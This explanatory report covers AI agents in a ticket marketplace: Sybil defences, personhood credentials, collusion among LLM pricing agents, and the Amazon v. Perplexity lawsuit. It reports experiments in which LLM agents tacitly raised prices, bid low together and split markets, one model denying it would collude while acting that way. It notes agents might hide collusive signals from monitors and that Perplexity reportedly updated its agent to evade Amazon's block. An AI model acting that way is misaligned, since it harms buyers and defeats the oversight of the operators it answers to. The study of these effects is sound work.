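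They also favour several issuers, so that no single organisation decides who counts as a person. But one person could then get a credential from each issuer. If the marketplace accepts *m* issuers and allows *L* tickets per credential, that person can buy *m* × *L* tickets. With three issuers and a limit of four, that is 12 tickets, which is more than the marketplace intended but far fewer than the 2,000 a reseller with 500 accounts could buy.

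### Tying agents to a verified person

An agent can carry evidence that a person has authorised it. World, an identity network that Sam Altman co-founded, launched AgentKit, a tool for this purpose, in March 2026. According to eWeek's *Sam Altman-Backed Startup Aims to Verify Humans Behind AI Transactions*, the most secure version of World's ID uses a device called the Orb, which scans a person's iris and converts the scan into an encrypted code. The person can then link agents to that ID.

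Exa's *What is AgentKit?* describes how Exa, a search service for agents, uses AgentKit to ration free searches. Exa sends the agent a challenge, which the agent signs with the key to its blockchain account. Exa then looks up the account in a directory called AgentBook and receives an anonymous identifier for the person behind it. Each person gets 100 free searches a month, shared among their agents, which must pay for any further searches. Unregistered agents can also pay to use the service, so the check restricts only free searches.

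This arrangement appears less private than the one Adler and colleagues propose. As Exa describes it, the identifier comes from a shared directory, so two sites that look up the same agent would get the same identifier and could compare records. A person's work agent and private agent would also share that identifier.

World tested a per-person limit by offering 500 hats labelled "Human in the Loop" to agents with verified owners. According to Unchained's *World expands AgentKit*, agents found the shop, applied a discount and completed the orders. Buyers in four countries claimed all 500 hats, and nobody could get a second one by creating another agent. The trial showed that software can enforce such a limit during a real purchase. It was a weak test of whether people would lend their credentials to others, because few resellers would borrow credentials to get a promotional hat.

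In DefiLlama's *World Foundation Research Engineer on Agentic Coding and proof-of-human*, a World engineer argues that payment alone can't ensure fair access to tickets, because agents that can pay can buy up scarce seats. World has an interest in this conclusion, but the reasoning holds whenever a reseller would pay more for an extra account than an honest fan would pay to enter.

### Rented credentials, exclusion and issuer power

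A personhood credential shows that a person enrolled, not that the same person is using it now. Adler and colleagues warn of "authentication farms", in which people verify accounts and then hand them over to bots. Bots can already get past CAPTCHAs in a similar way, by sending them to human solvers for a fraction of a cent each.

Agents could make it more convenient to rent out a credential, because the owner would only have to authorise the reseller's agent once, rather than give away a phone or sit at a screen during the sale. If 500 people each did this for $15, the reseller would still keep most of the $40 from each account. An owner who expects to use the marketplace again should ask for more, because a ban would follow the credential, but somebody who never goes to concerts has little to lose. Adler and colleagues discuss theft and sale at length but have no field data on what people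 would charge, so it is hard to say how much protection a credential adds.

Credentials also shut out people who can't get them. Around 850 million people have no official identity document, according to figures cited by Adler and colleagues, and refugees may struggle to keep one valid. An issuer that relies on special hardware can serve only people in places that have it. A company can't hold a personal credential, so a business that runs a pricing agent would need an organisational credential or the personal credential of a responsible employee.

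Issuers gain power as more sites rely on them. A government could deny credentials to its critics, and a dishonest issuer could create imaginary people for its own use. Dina (2026), in *World Foundation raises $52 million in token sale to scale proof-of-human infrastructure*, reports that investors bought World's cryptocurrency, which they can't sell for 12 months, as the network expanded its links with Zoom, Docusign, Okta and Tinder. Those investors benefit if more people enrol and more sites demand the credential, which may not be best for users. Adler and colleagues say such tokens could complicate the relationship between issuers and holders. They recommend outside audits and a choice of issuers, although each additional issuer gives a reseller's helpers another credential to rent out.

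### Limits per principal

Allowing each person more than one agent is often harmless. For example, a fan could use one agent to watch ticket prices, another to compare seating plans and a third to buy. If all three share a limit of four tickets, the fan gains no advantage over someone with only one agent.

The useful rule caps what each principal takes or influences through all of their agents combined. If a principal's agents buy *x*₁ to *x*ₖ tickets, the marketplace should check that:

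*x*₁ + *x*₂ + … + *x*ₖ ≤ *L*

The same approach gives each principal one vote or one free trial, however many agents ask for it. Capping the number of agents makes sense where each agent causes problems, such as slowing down the site with its requests.

Checking fairness separately for each identity can make an unfair result look fair. *On Sybil Proofness in Competitive Combinatorial Exchanges* shows that a market can pass its fairness test for every identity while one principal still has good reason to envy another who uses more identities. The paper recommends adding up what each principal receives across all their identities.

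The cap also has to apply to each customer of a shopping company, because a four-ticket limit on the whole company would shut out most of them. The marketplace therefore needs a separate pseudonym for each customer. Adler and colleagues suggest that personhood credentials could similarly link several agents to one unnamed principal. A seller would then notice if five discouragingly low offers all came from the same buyer.

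### Making newcomers earn trust

A platform that can't identify returning offenders can make a new identity less valuable than an old one. Friedman and Resnick analysed this approach in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (2001) and explained why free name changes lead people to distrust newcomers. In their model, people repeatedly meet strangers and decide whether to cooperate. Cooperation can survive if newcomers accept worse treatment until they have a good record. Friedman and Resnick proved that no other stable arrangement produces significantly more cooperation when people sometimes make mistakes.

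Suppose a seller can earn an extra $100 by selling one fake ticket and then returning under a new name. The seller can keep doing this if new sellers earn as much as established ones. If new sellers instead earn $10 a week less for their first ten weeks, starting over costs $100, which cancels the gain. But the same rule would cost 1,000 honest new sellers $100,000 in total, and a fan with only two spare tickets to sell might never get past the period of lower earnings.

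Friedman and Resnick considered charging newcomers an entry fee. A platform can trust newcomers who have paid, but it loses those who expect to earn less than the fee. The two researchers also described free pseudonyms that users cannot replace. Cryptography would keep the issuer from learning who had which one. Personhood credentials apply much the same idea.

Waiting periods work less well against agents, since an operator can let 500 accounts age together with about as much effort as one. Dues in the form of real purchases or lost earnings are harder to avoid, because the operator has to pay them for each account.

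### Links between accounts

SybilGuard, which Haifeng Yu and colleagues introduced in 2006, uses friendships to limit false identities. It assumes that few links connect fake accounts to honest ones, because most people won't befriend a fake. Each user randomly chooses which friend comes next on a route through the network and keeps those choices. An established user accepts a newcomer if their routes cross.

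Long routes that start from honest users nearly always cross. Routes from fake accounts must go through the few links to honest users, where the fixed routing choices make many of them merge. This limits how many fake accounts can pass, but only loosely, to roughly 2,000 per such link in a network of a million users.

Evidence from Renren, a Chinese social network, contradicted the central assumption that fake accounts cluster together behind a few links to real users. Zhi Yang and colleagues studied more than 650,000 fake accounts there in *Uncovering Social Network Sybils in the Wild* (2011). Most had befriended real users. Only a small portion were linked to other fake accounts, and most of those links were accidental. The researchers had more success using behaviour, such as how many friend requests an account sent and how often people accepted them, and their detector found over 100,000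 fake accounts.

The study covered only one network, so graph defences may still work on others. It suggests that a link is weak evidence when people accept strangers freely. Most agents have no friendships to examine, but payments between them can serve as links.

*AgentValve*, a proposed system for payments between agents, uses such links to limit losses without trying to identify fake accounts. Each link has a capacity in dollars, and an agent can pay a stranger only if the links between them have enough unused capacity. The payment reserves that capacity, which good or neutral feedback releases and bad feedback uses up. If honest agents have two links of $10 each into an attacker's group, they can have at most $20 at risk there at any time, however many fake agents the attacker creates.

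An attacker could also pose as a buyer and leave unfair complaints to use up honest agents' capacity. *AgentValve* limits this damage to a multiple of what the attacker has paid honest sellers. If routes can have at most four links, the multiple is three, so an attacker who has paid them $100 can destroy no more than $300 of capacity.

The losses stayed within the limit in simulations with up to 10,000 false identities. Approving a common payment cost about $0.04 to $0.21, which is reasonable for a concert ticket but not for a one-cent search. Honest new sellers also have to pay under this design, because they have no incoming links and must buy the first one from a trusted member.

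### Grouping agents by behaviour

A marketplace can also look for groups of accounts that seem to share an owner. *AgentValve* explains that Xiong and colleagues flagged most reviewers in three blockchain registries by finding accounts that had received their first money from the same source. An operator can evade this check by funding each account from a different source, and the check can wrongly flag unrelated customers of the same cryptocurrency exchange.

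Similar behaviour is weak evidence that agents share an owner, because 500 fans using the same shopping app would also have agents that behave alike. The marketplace would learn more from whether the agents compete with one another. Agents for 500 separate fans should compete for the best seats, while one reseller's agents have no reason to bid against each other. A lack of competition still doesn't prove common ownership, because separate owners might have agreed not to compete.

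When the marketplace suspects a group, asking its members for more evidence is therefore better than banning them or keeping their bonds. It could apply one shared ticket limit to the group and lift it for each member who presents a personhood credential. Real fans would face a delay, and the reseller would have to find more people willing to lend credentials.

### The 500 newcomers

When the 500 agents with fresh keys arrive just before a concert sale, the marketplace has little time to observe them. The defences would demand different things from one reseller with 500 accounts and from one honest fan:

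| Defence | One reseller with 500 accounts | One honest fan |
|---|---|---|
| Phone code, at the average US price | About $130 | A phone number |
| $2 entry cost | $1,000 | $2 |
| $76 bond | $38,000 on deposit, with an expected loss of $19,000 | $76 on deposit, with an expected loss of $0.76 |
| Personhood credential | Up to 499 other people's credentials | One credential |
| Waiting period | Accounts opened early enough | The same wait |
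| Links to trusted accounts | Purchases from honest sellers | A purchase history |

A waiting period would keep every newcomer out of tonight's sale, including genuine fans. Checking for links to trusted accounts wouldn't help either, because none of the agents has any. Grouping the agents might reveal that they share a bank card, but the marketplace couldn't count on the reseller using only one. The marketplace would have to rely mainly on bonds and credentials.

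If the marketplace accepts either a bond or a credential, the reseller will choose whichever is cheaper. With the bond, each account costs an average of $40, including the $2 entry cost, so the reseller makes no profit. Renting a credential for $15 instead lowers the cost to $17, leaving a profit of $23 per account, or about $11,500 in total.

The marketplace could close that gap by also asking credential holders for a smaller bond. At the same 50% chance of detection, this bond would need to be at least (40 − 2 − 15) / 0.5 = $46. A fan with a credential would deposit $46, and a fan without one could still enter with $76. The reseller would expect to pay $40 per account either way, as long as the marketplace had estimated the rental price and the detection rate correctly and the reseller couldn't buy up the best seats.

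## Collusion between separately owned agents

If ten pricing agents on a ticket marketplace raise the price of balcony seats for one concert from $60 to $80 on the same afternoon, one reseller might own all ten, or ten separate sellers might be coordinating. The sellers might also be unconnected, with agents that run the same AI model and react to the same news in the same way.

### Telling three patterns apart

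One way to separate these cases is to ask whether the problem would go away if the marketplace knew every agent's true principal.

| Pattern | Who is behind the ten agents | If the marketplace knew every principal |
|---|---|---|
| Sybil attack | One reseller | It could treat the ten agents as one seller and apply its limits to the total |
| Collusion | Ten sellers who coordinate | It would have ten names, and the seats would still cost $80 |
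| Correlated behaviour | Ten unconnected sellers whose agents share a model | It would have ten names, and the seats would still cost $80 |

In the first case, personhood credentials and similar defences would stop buyers from mistaking one seller for ten competitors, though a reseller with enough tickets could keep charging $80. These defences don't help in the other two cases, because every identity is genuine.

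Jun Yeong Lee's *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) gives a clear example of correlated behaviour. In Lee's simulated market, every seller that used a Gemini model from Google opened at a price of 3.00, and every seller that used a Claude model from Anthropic opened at 2.50, in all 220 cases for each model. The agents set these prices before seeing any rival's price. In four of the 20 runs where all the sellers used Gemini, they stayed at 3.00, well above the monopoly price of 2.05. Buyers overpaid, and each seller earned less than half of what it would have earned by competing.

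### Explicit and tacit collusion

In explicit collusion, the parties communicate and reach an agreement. For example, two sellers' agents might exchange messages and agree to charge $80. *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) cites an experiment by Andon Labs in which language models colluded using the means of communication available to them. Reid and colleagues add that agents might evade monitoring by hiding collusive signals in ordinary-looking messages.

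Tacit collusion needs no messages. Each seller keeps its price high because it expects the other to answer a price cut with one of its own. Suppose two sellers have similar seats and choose a high or a low price each week, with these weekly profits:

| | Seller B charges the high price | Seller B charges the low price |
|---|---|---|
| **Seller A charges the high price** | $600 each | A earns $100, B earns $900 |
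| **Seller A charges the low price** | A earns $900, B earns $100 | $400 each |

If the two sellers compete only once, each does better with the low price whatever the other does, so both choose it and earn $400. If they compete every week, each can start with the high price and switch permanently to the low price if the other cuts. A seller who cuts then earns $900 once and $400 a week afterwards, instead of the $600 a week each earns while both keep the high price.

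Let *δ* be the value today of a dollar of next week's profit. A patient seller has a *δ* close to 1. The high price lasts if:

600 / (1 − *δ*) ≥ 900 + 400 × *δ* / (1 − *δ*)

which simplifies to:

*δ* ≥ (900 − 600) / (900 − 400) = 0.6

Both sellers have to be this patient, so one impatient seller is enough to bring the price down. Each must also be able to see the other's price cuts. Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) use a model of this kind in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* to predict that differences in patience or in access to data will make collusion harder.

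Software can make collusion easier by reacting faster to price cuts. A seller who values next week's dollar at 50 cents would cut its price if its rival took a week to react. If the rival reacted within a day, the same seller would keep its price high, because it values tomorrow's dollar at about 91 cents.

Ticket sales for a concert also end on a known date. If two fans know they will never sell against each other again, neither has a reason to keep the price high in the final week, and so neither has a reason to do so the week before. The end of one sale matters less to professional resellers because they meet again at the next concert.

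### Experiments with language models

The payoff table shows that a high price can last, but not that agents will arrive at one. Fish and colleagues tested whether they would, using two agents based on GPT-4. Each agent set one firm's price for 300 rounds, with instructions to maximise long-run profit. The agents saw both prices after each round and could leave notes for themselves, but they could not communicate with each other, and nobody told them that the rival was software.

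The researchers did 21 runs with each of two sets of instructions, and prices generally ended above the competitive level with both. One set included the point that undercutting a competitor usually increases sales. The other contained only repeated reminders that profit was important, and it led to higher prices than the first and profits close to a monopolist's. A marketplace would have little reason to object to either set.

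To look for a cause, Fish and colleagues returned to earlier points in the runs and replaced an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding a price war. This raised the agent's price by about 5% of a monopolist's markup. Sentences about undercutting lowered the price by a similar amount. Trying to avoid a price war therefore explains part of the effect, though apparently not most of it.

Newer models still do this. In February 2026, the researchers repeated the experiment with GPT-5.2 and got an average price of 1.79, compared with 1.47 under competition and 1.92 under a monopoly.

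Agents can collude by dividing a market as well as by matching prices. *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024) reports that agents selling several products divided the market among themselves. On the ticket marketplace, one agent might sell only balcony seats and leave the stalls to another. Buyers' agents can benefit from collusion too. When Fish and colleagues had two agents bid against each other in repeated auctions, agents whose instructions stressed the savings from lower bids often bid well below what the item was worth to them, which cost the auctioneer money.

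### Conditions that weaken collusion

Keppo and colleagues varied the sellers in a similar experiment, using agents based on the open model DeepSeek-R1:

| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| One patient and one short-sighted agent | 10% |
| Two agents with unequal access to price data | 7% |
| One patient agent and one simpler program that learns by trial and error | 8% |
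| Two patient agents with models of different sizes | 21% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |

The results for patience and data agree with the theory. But Fish and colleagues found that telling both agents to prefer earlier profits barely changed the average price (1.685, compared with 1.689 without that instruction) and made the agents write about price wars more often. Requiring sellers to give their agents short-term goals might therefore do little to lower prices.

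Lee's results cast doubt on whether having more sellers reliably protects against collusion. Lee put four sellers in each market, using the cheapest model from each of four providers, and ran each combination 20 times for 200 rounds. The table shows how much of the possible gain from collusion the sellers captured on average, where 0% is the competitive profit and 100% is the monopoly profit.

| Models used by the four sellers | Share of the gain captured |
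|---|---|
| Four Claude | 79% |
| Four Gemini | 72% |
| Four DeepSeek | 24% |
| Four GPT | −15% |
| Two Gemini and two Claude | 92% |
| Two Gemini and two DeepSeek | 73% |
| Two Claude and two DeepSeek | 33% |
| One of each | 2% |

Four Claude agents charged over 40% more than the competitive price, while Keppo and colleagues' four DeepSeek agents charged only 11% more. The figure for GPT is negative because those agents let their prices drift so far above the monopoly level that they lost too many customers, not because buyers got low prices.

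Mixing models didn't reliably reduce collusion. Gemini's prices started and settled highest, and they tended to pull its rivals' prices up. Only the market with one of each model was clearly more competitive than the average single-model market. Even that result is statistically fragile, because it passed one of Lee's tests after a correction for multiple comparisons but failed another. Lee expects the ranking of models to change as companies release new ones.

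### German petrol stations

The best evidence from a real market comes from older pricing software. In *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) studied German petrol stations, where such software became widely available in 2017. They found that the software raised margins (the difference between price and cost) only at stations with local competitors. In areas with two or three stations, margins rose only if all of them adopted it.

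The published abstract contains no percentages, but Clark and Ershov (2023) summarise the accepted version in an article also titled *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*. Adoption raised margins by roughly 15% overall. In areas with two or three stations, margins rose by almost 40% where all had adopted, compared with areas where none had. An earlier working paper by Assad put the increase at 9% for stations with competitors and 28% for pairs of stations that both adopted, so accounts of the study differ.

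The researchers had no list of stations that used the software, so they looked for sudden changes in four habits, such as how often a station changed its price and how quickly it responded to rivals. They counted a station as an adopter if at least two of these changed within four weeks, and about 20% of all stations met this test. Stations that chose the software might have differed from others in ways that also affected their margins. To allow for this, the researchers predicted whether each station would adopt the software from how widely its brand had adopted it.

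After all the stations in an area had adopted the software, they became more likely to cut their prices immediately when a rival did, but no more likely to follow a price increase. This fits the threat in the payoff table, although ordinary competitors match price cuts too. The researchers also didn't know whether neighbouring stations used the same software.

### Entry conditions aimed at collusion

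A marketplace can require sellers to disclose which accounts have the same owner, which pricing service they use and which model their agents run. Sellers can lie, and an outsider often can't verify the model, but the rule gives the marketplace clear grounds to act if it later discovers the truth. The marketplace can't rely on asking the agent instead. When Fish and colleagues asked ChatGPT whether it would lead a seller to collude, the answer was no, although pricing agents based on a GPT-4 model had done something close to that in their experiments.

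The marketplace could also limit how many of a concert's seats one pricing service controls. If forty sellers hire the same service, one operator acts for forty principals. Clark and Ershov warn that a service that collects data from all its customers can become a hub through which they coordinate. Plaintiffs in more than 20 US lawsuits accused RealPage, whose software helps landlords set rents, of playing this role. The petrol study gives some support for a limit, since margins in small markets didn't rise while some stations did not use pricing software.

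Limiting one model's share is riskier. In Lee's four-seller market, a 50% limit would have allowed two Gemini and two Claude agents, the most collusive combination. A 25% limit would have required four different models, the combination that made the market nearly competitive. The marketplace would also have to turn away a seller whose preferred model had reached its limit, based on results that may not last. Different sizes of the same model should probably count together toward the limit, because they colluded about as much as identical models in Keppo and colleagues' experiment.

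To address explicit collusion, the marketplace could block direct messages between sellers' agents, or carry and record them itself, but it can't stop the agents from communicating elsewhere. *Sticky Collusion* (Cahyono, 2026) reviews studies suggesting that monitoring and limiting messages reduces coordination, and that enforced rules work better than instructing agents not to collude.

Tacit collusion requires only that sellers can see each other's prices. The marketplace can't easily hide prices from sellers' agents, which can look at listings as buyers do. It could instead let sellers change prices only once a week. In the earlier example, the impatient seller would then have a reason to cut its price, because the rival couldn't respond for a week. But sellers would also be slower to lower prices for unsold seats as the concert approached.

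A marketplace could also admit agents only if their operators keep logs of the agents' instructions, the data they received, their notes and every price they set, and share them on request. An investigator could then rerun an agent from an earlier point, as Fish and colleagues did, to see whether it would have cut its price had it expected no retaliation. Searching the notes for suspicious words would be less useful. In Lee's study, DeepSeek agents mentioned collusion in 34% of rounds and Claude agents in 21%, even though markets with only DeepSeek agents were much less collusive.

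Clark and Ershov also suggest that competition authorities could test pricing software in simulated markets before firms use it. The marketplace could add such a test to its entry checks, but an agent's behaviour depends on its rivals. The same DeepSeek model captured 24% of the possible gain when every seller used it and 87% when two of the four sellers used Gemini.

### Monitoring prices after entry

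The marketplace can observe how a particular group of agents behaves only once they are trading. It could look for prices that rise together, or for a price cut that rivals match at once before everyone returns to the old price. One seller's records might look innocent, so the marketplace has to compare all the sellers of similar seats.

Matched price moves can be easy to miss because agents may stop changing their prices once those prices are high. After the first 30 rounds of Lee's experiment, Gemini agents changed their prices in only 8% of rounds and Claude agents in 3%. A monitor that started late would find few price changes to compare. The marketplace should therefore also compare price levels with those at similar concerts and check whether sellers who used to compete now keep to separate sections.

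Agents that aren't colluding can produce the same patterns. If the marketplace raises its fee by $5 a ticket, ten honest agents may all raise their prices by $5 within the hour. If they raise them by $20, the fee explains only part of the increase, but the rest could be a response to news that the band has cancelled its other dates. A monitor has to allow for shared causes like these before it treats matching moves as suspicious.

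High prices don't prove collusion. *Competition in Pricing Algorithms* (Brown and MacKay, 2023) shows that simple algorithms that respond to rivals' prices can raise prices even when firms are competing. The marketplace should therefore treat an alert as a reason to request logs and an explanation, and suspend an agent only if stronger evidence emerges.

### Whom to suspend

Suspension is simplest when messages show an agreement. With tacit collusion, it is hard to decide which agent to remove. In Lee's markets with two Gemini and two DeepSeek agents, the Gemini agents kept the price up, but the DeepSeek agents charged slightly less and earned more. Suspending the agents with the highest prices would remove those that had gained least.

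Suspending an agent also leaves fewer competitors. In Keppo and colleagues' experiment, prices were 3% above the competitive level with five sellers and 11% above it with four, so removing one of five colluding sellers could raise prices further. Replacing the suspended agent may not help either. Cahyono found that when pairs of agents were rewarded for approving each other's work without proper checks, collusion often returned after one of them was replaced, as long as the reward continued.

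A less drastic measure would be to let the sellers stay but have them set prices by hand for a few weeks. The marketplace would keep the same number of competitors and could see whether prices fell without the agents.

### Competition law and shared data

Competition law gives the marketplace limited help against tacit collusion. According to *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (2024), the usual interpretation of the main US antitrust statute requires an express agreement. Clark and Ershov write that a firm's independent decision to adopt pricing software wouldn't break the law in most jurisdictions. Sellers still can't assume that ignorance will protect them. Fish and colleagues quote Daniel Glad of the US Justice Department, who said in 2026 that "'The model did it' is not compliance."

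The law can also limit how a marketplace responds to collusion. If every seller had to publish its agent's logs, rivals could use them to predict one another's prices, which would help them collude. Keppo and colleagues note that the Justice Department's case against RealPage targeted information-sharing for a similar reason. Fish and colleagues cite a law firm's advice against publicly disclosing details of pricing algorithms, because regulators could interpret disclosure as communication with competitors.

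The marketplace should therefore keep sellers' logs confidential and never use them to recommend prices to other sellers. Even a public list of which model each seller uses could help rivals anticipate one another. An outside auditor could hold the logs and report only its findings. Using an auditor would also reduce a conflict of interest, since a marketplace that takes a percentage of each sale may earn more when ticket prices are high.

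## Whether a platform may refuse an agent

A ticket marketplace gains little from checking agents unless it is allowed to refuse some of them. A customer whose agent is refused could object that the account is theirs and that they are entitled to choose which software to use with it. The main test of this conflict so far is a US lawsuit in which Amazon has tried to keep Perplexity's shopping assistant out of its store.

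### The argument for exclusion

The marketplace could argue as follows:

1. It owns its servers and software.
2. It bears the costs when agents commit fraud or overload the site.
3. Whoever owns a system and bears the costs of its use may set the terms of that use.
4. The marketplace may therefore refuse any agent that its terms exclude.

When a browser assistant reads a listing, it reads a copy that the marketplace has already sent to the customer's computer. The marketplace owns its servers but not that computer, so it has no obvious right to decide which programs may look at the customer's screen.

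Agents can cost a platform money, but how much depends on what they do. If an agent reserves forty seats and abandons them, the marketplace loses sales, while an agent that buys two seats may cost no more than a human customer. These costs are therefore a better reason for request limits, fees or bonds than for a ban on all agents.

Some of the risk also falls on customers. Chen (2026), in *Perplexity hit with class action lawsuit over Comet browser's privacy lapse*, reports a dispute over whether a setting in Perplexity's Comet browser effectively controls access to browsing history. A platform could cite such allegations as a reason to protect its customers, but customers could reply that the risk is theirs to take. In an August 2026 court filing summarised by MLex (2026), Amazon argues that agents' mistakes can also harm site owners and the public, and that owners are "best positioned"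 to guard against those mistakes.

The third premise is the most contested. Eric Goldman, who teaches internet law, discusses it in comments on McCarthy's post *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (2026). He accepts that site owners need legal power to refuse visitors so they can fend off hostile attacks, but expects them to claim more than they need. If any site could turn its preferences into legal barriers, people might have to research whether they had permission before visiting each one.

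### The argument for delegation

The customer's argument also has three premises:

1. A customer may enter their own account.
2. They may use tools to do so.
3. An agent is such a tool.
4. The customer may therefore enter the account through an agent.

A platform can object that it set conditions on the customer's access to the account. If the customer agreed not to use agents, the right to log in doesn't cancel that promise. But the promise binds only the customer, and breaking it isn't necessarily a crime.

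People already use browsers, password managers and screen readers without asking each site for permission. Ticket sales are a partial exception. The US BOTS Act of 2016 makes it illegal to bypass the technical controls that ticket sellers use to enforce purchase limits. The Act restricts what people do with software, so it doesn't forbid using an agent that respects those controls to buy two tickets.

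It is harder to settle whether an agent is just another tool. Rijo (2026) reports in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* that Perplexity compared its assistant to the Safari browser filling in an address at checkout. Amazon replied that an agent does much more than display pages, and that Perplexity itself had said the assistant behaved like an efficient human shopper.

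Kolt (2026), in the *Notre Dame Law Review*, uses the law on people who act for others to identify problems with AI agents, including discretion and loyalty. Autofill has no discretion because it copies an address the customer saved, but an agent told to find "good seats" has to decide what counts as good, and its developer might profit from steering that choice. A shop can usually refuse to deal with somebody's assistant, so if the agent is more like a hired assistant than a tool, the customer would have to claim a right to appoint a representative whom the shop must accept.

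Both arguments could be partly right. A customer might commit no crime by using an agent, and the marketplace might still be free to block it.

### How Comet's Assistant works

Comet runs on the user's own computer and has an optional agent called the Assistant. When a customer asks it to find something on Amazon, it works in a loop:

1. The browser requests a page from Amazon and displays it.
2. The Assistant takes a screenshot and sends it from the customer's computer to Perplexity's servers.
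3. Perplexity's servers send back instructions for navigating the page.
4. The browser follows them and sends Amazon the next request.

Perplexity's servers direct the shopping but do not contact Amazon's servers directly. The *Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation* (2026), which Mozilla and three other organisations joined in support of Perplexity, explained this arrangement to the appeals court. Rijo writes that the judges found the explanation consistent with both companies' accounts.

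Amazon had objected to Comet well before it sued. Its complaint alleges that Amazon put up a technical barrier on 19 August 2025 and that Perplexity released an update to evade it within 24 hours, according to PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace*. Amazon also contacted Perplexity's chief executive twice that September. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) reports that Perplexity declined to use a User-Agent header that would have let Amazon recognise and block the Assistant.

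### The March injunction

Amazon sued in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main federal law against hacking, and a similar California law. To win under the CFAA, it had to show that Perplexity:

- intentionally accessed a computer,
- without authorisation or beyond what it was authorised to do,
- and so obtained information from a protected computer,
- causing losses of at least $5,000 within a year.

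An earlier ruling supported Amazon's position. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, ruled against a company that kept using Facebook after Facebook told it to stop. Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) explains that, under this ruling, a platform could revoke a third party's access even if users had willingly shared their passwords. No court had applied the rule to AI agents before Amazon's case.

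On 9 March 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney granted Amazon a preliminary injunction against Perplexity, a temporary order that applies during a case. She found that Amazon would probably win because it had not authorised Perplexity's access, regardless of what its customers had permitted (Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA*). The order barred Perplexity from using agents in Amazon's protected systems and told it to destroy the data it had obtained that way (eWeek's *Amazon Wins Injunction Against Perplexity Over Comet Browser Access*).

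Chesney delayed the order for seven days so that Perplexity could ask the Ninth Circuit to intervene. The appeals court then paused the order before it took effect, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026).

### The ruling of 4 August 2026

A panel of three judges overturned the injunction on 4 August. Judge Milan Smith's opinion turned on the word "accesses":

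1. The CFAA applies to "whoever" intentionally accesses a computer, meaning a person or an organisation.
2. The Assistant is a tool, so it can't be the one that accesses Amazon's computers.
3. To access a computer is to enter it. Perplexity received screenshots and sent instructions, which isn't entering Amazon's computers.
4. The customer was therefore the one who accessed them, with the Assistant's help.

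The judges accepted a version of the delegation argument's third premise, but only for the purposes of the statute. Because they concluded that Perplexity hadn't accessed Amazon's computers, they didn't have to decide whether a customer's permission outweighs a platform's refusal.

The panel distinguished *Power Ventures* because Power's own systems had caused messages to appear on Facebook. Ropes & Gray add that the earlier court focused on authorisation and assumed, without much analysis, that Power had accessed Facebook's servers. The panel considered a case about BrandTotal more similar. BrandTotal's browser extension collected data that Facebook had already sent to users' computers. The Assistant was more active than that extension, but neither company's servers contacted the platform directly.

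The judges also applied the rule of lenity, under which courts resolve doubts about a criminal law in favour of the accused. The CFAA has criminal penalties, and Amazon's reading could have exposed ordinary people to prosecution for shopping with an AI browser. The California claim failed for the same reason as the federal one. California's law defines access more broadly, but it still applies only to a person who gains or causes access.

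Amazon's evidence of harm didn't persuade the panel either. Amazon argued in part that the Assistant might not choose the best product or price, which the judges considered weak and abstract. They also rejected Amazon's cybersecurity concerns. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) quotes Smith as writing that an injunction "would impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology", and reports that the court refused on 10 September to reconsider.

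The case then returned to the lower court, where Amazon filed an amended complaint on 21 September. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the complaint relies on contract law and accuses Perplexity of telling the appeals court something that Perplexity's own servers contradicted. The August ruling depended on which computers had communicated with each other, so evidence that Perplexity's servers had contacted Amazon's after all could reopen the question of access.

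### Contracts and other claims

Smith wrote, "We do not establish a new legal regime governing agentic AI." Smith's opinion covers only the two anti-hacking laws, on the evidence before the court, and a footnote preserves Amazon's ability to regulate access through its terms of service.

A company can defeat a CFAA claim and still lose for breach of contract. The data company hiQ persuaded the Ninth Circuit that collecting public LinkedIn profiles wasn't unauthorised access. A lower court later found that hiQ had broken LinkedIn's user agreement by collecting data and using fake profiles. The case ended with a $500,000 judgment and a permanent injunction against hiQ, according to Ropes & Gray.

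Contract law may be less convenient against a shopping assistant, because the customer has accepted Amazon's terms but the assistant's developer may not have. Amazon could close the customer's account or sue the customer for breach of contract, but either would punish someone who wants to buy from it. To reach the developer, Amazon would need to show that the developer had also accepted the terms, or bring a different claim. Ropes & Gray mention unfair competition and trespass to chattels, which means wrongly interfering with someone's property, in this case a server.

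Amazon can control sellers' agents more directly, through its contracts with sellers. Its seller terms of March 2026 require agents to identify themselves and to stop when Amazon asks. If a seller's pricing agent ignores that request, the seller has broken its contract with Amazon, and Amazon doesn't need to prove who "accessed" its computers. The ticket marketplace could impose the same conditions on the unknown seller before letting its agent change prices.

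Goldman compares Amazon's case with a 2007 dispute over Hannah Montana tickets. In Goldman's interpretation, a company called RMG supplied software that ticket brokers used to grab scarce seats, and passed their requests through many internet addresses so that Ticketmaster would block fewer of them. Ticketmaster won on several legal theories. Under the new reasoning, a court might hold that the brokers, not RMG, had accessed Ticketmaster's site, or that RMG had done enough to be responsible itself. Goldman worries that judges will draw this line inconsistently and that defendants will spend a lot of money finding out where it falls.

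### Technical blocking

The ruling denied Amazon a court order against Perplexity, but it didn't oblige Amazon to serve Comet's users. Amazon remains free to use technical barriers, and on 20 September it began blocking Meta's agent, Muse. People who sent Muse to shop there saw a message saying that access by an "unauthorized AI agent" violated the Conditions of Use they had accepted. Meta had already declined a request to remove Amazon from Muse.

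Blocking is less effective against an assistant that runs in a customer's own browser, because the platform can't easily recognise it. A developer may also update the agent to get past the block, as Amazon says Perplexity did. Under the panel's reasoning, such an update wouldn't by itself mean that Perplexity had accessed Amazon's computers. It could still matter in a contract or tort claim, and Smith's opinion expressly left tort claims open.

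### The same purchase from two places

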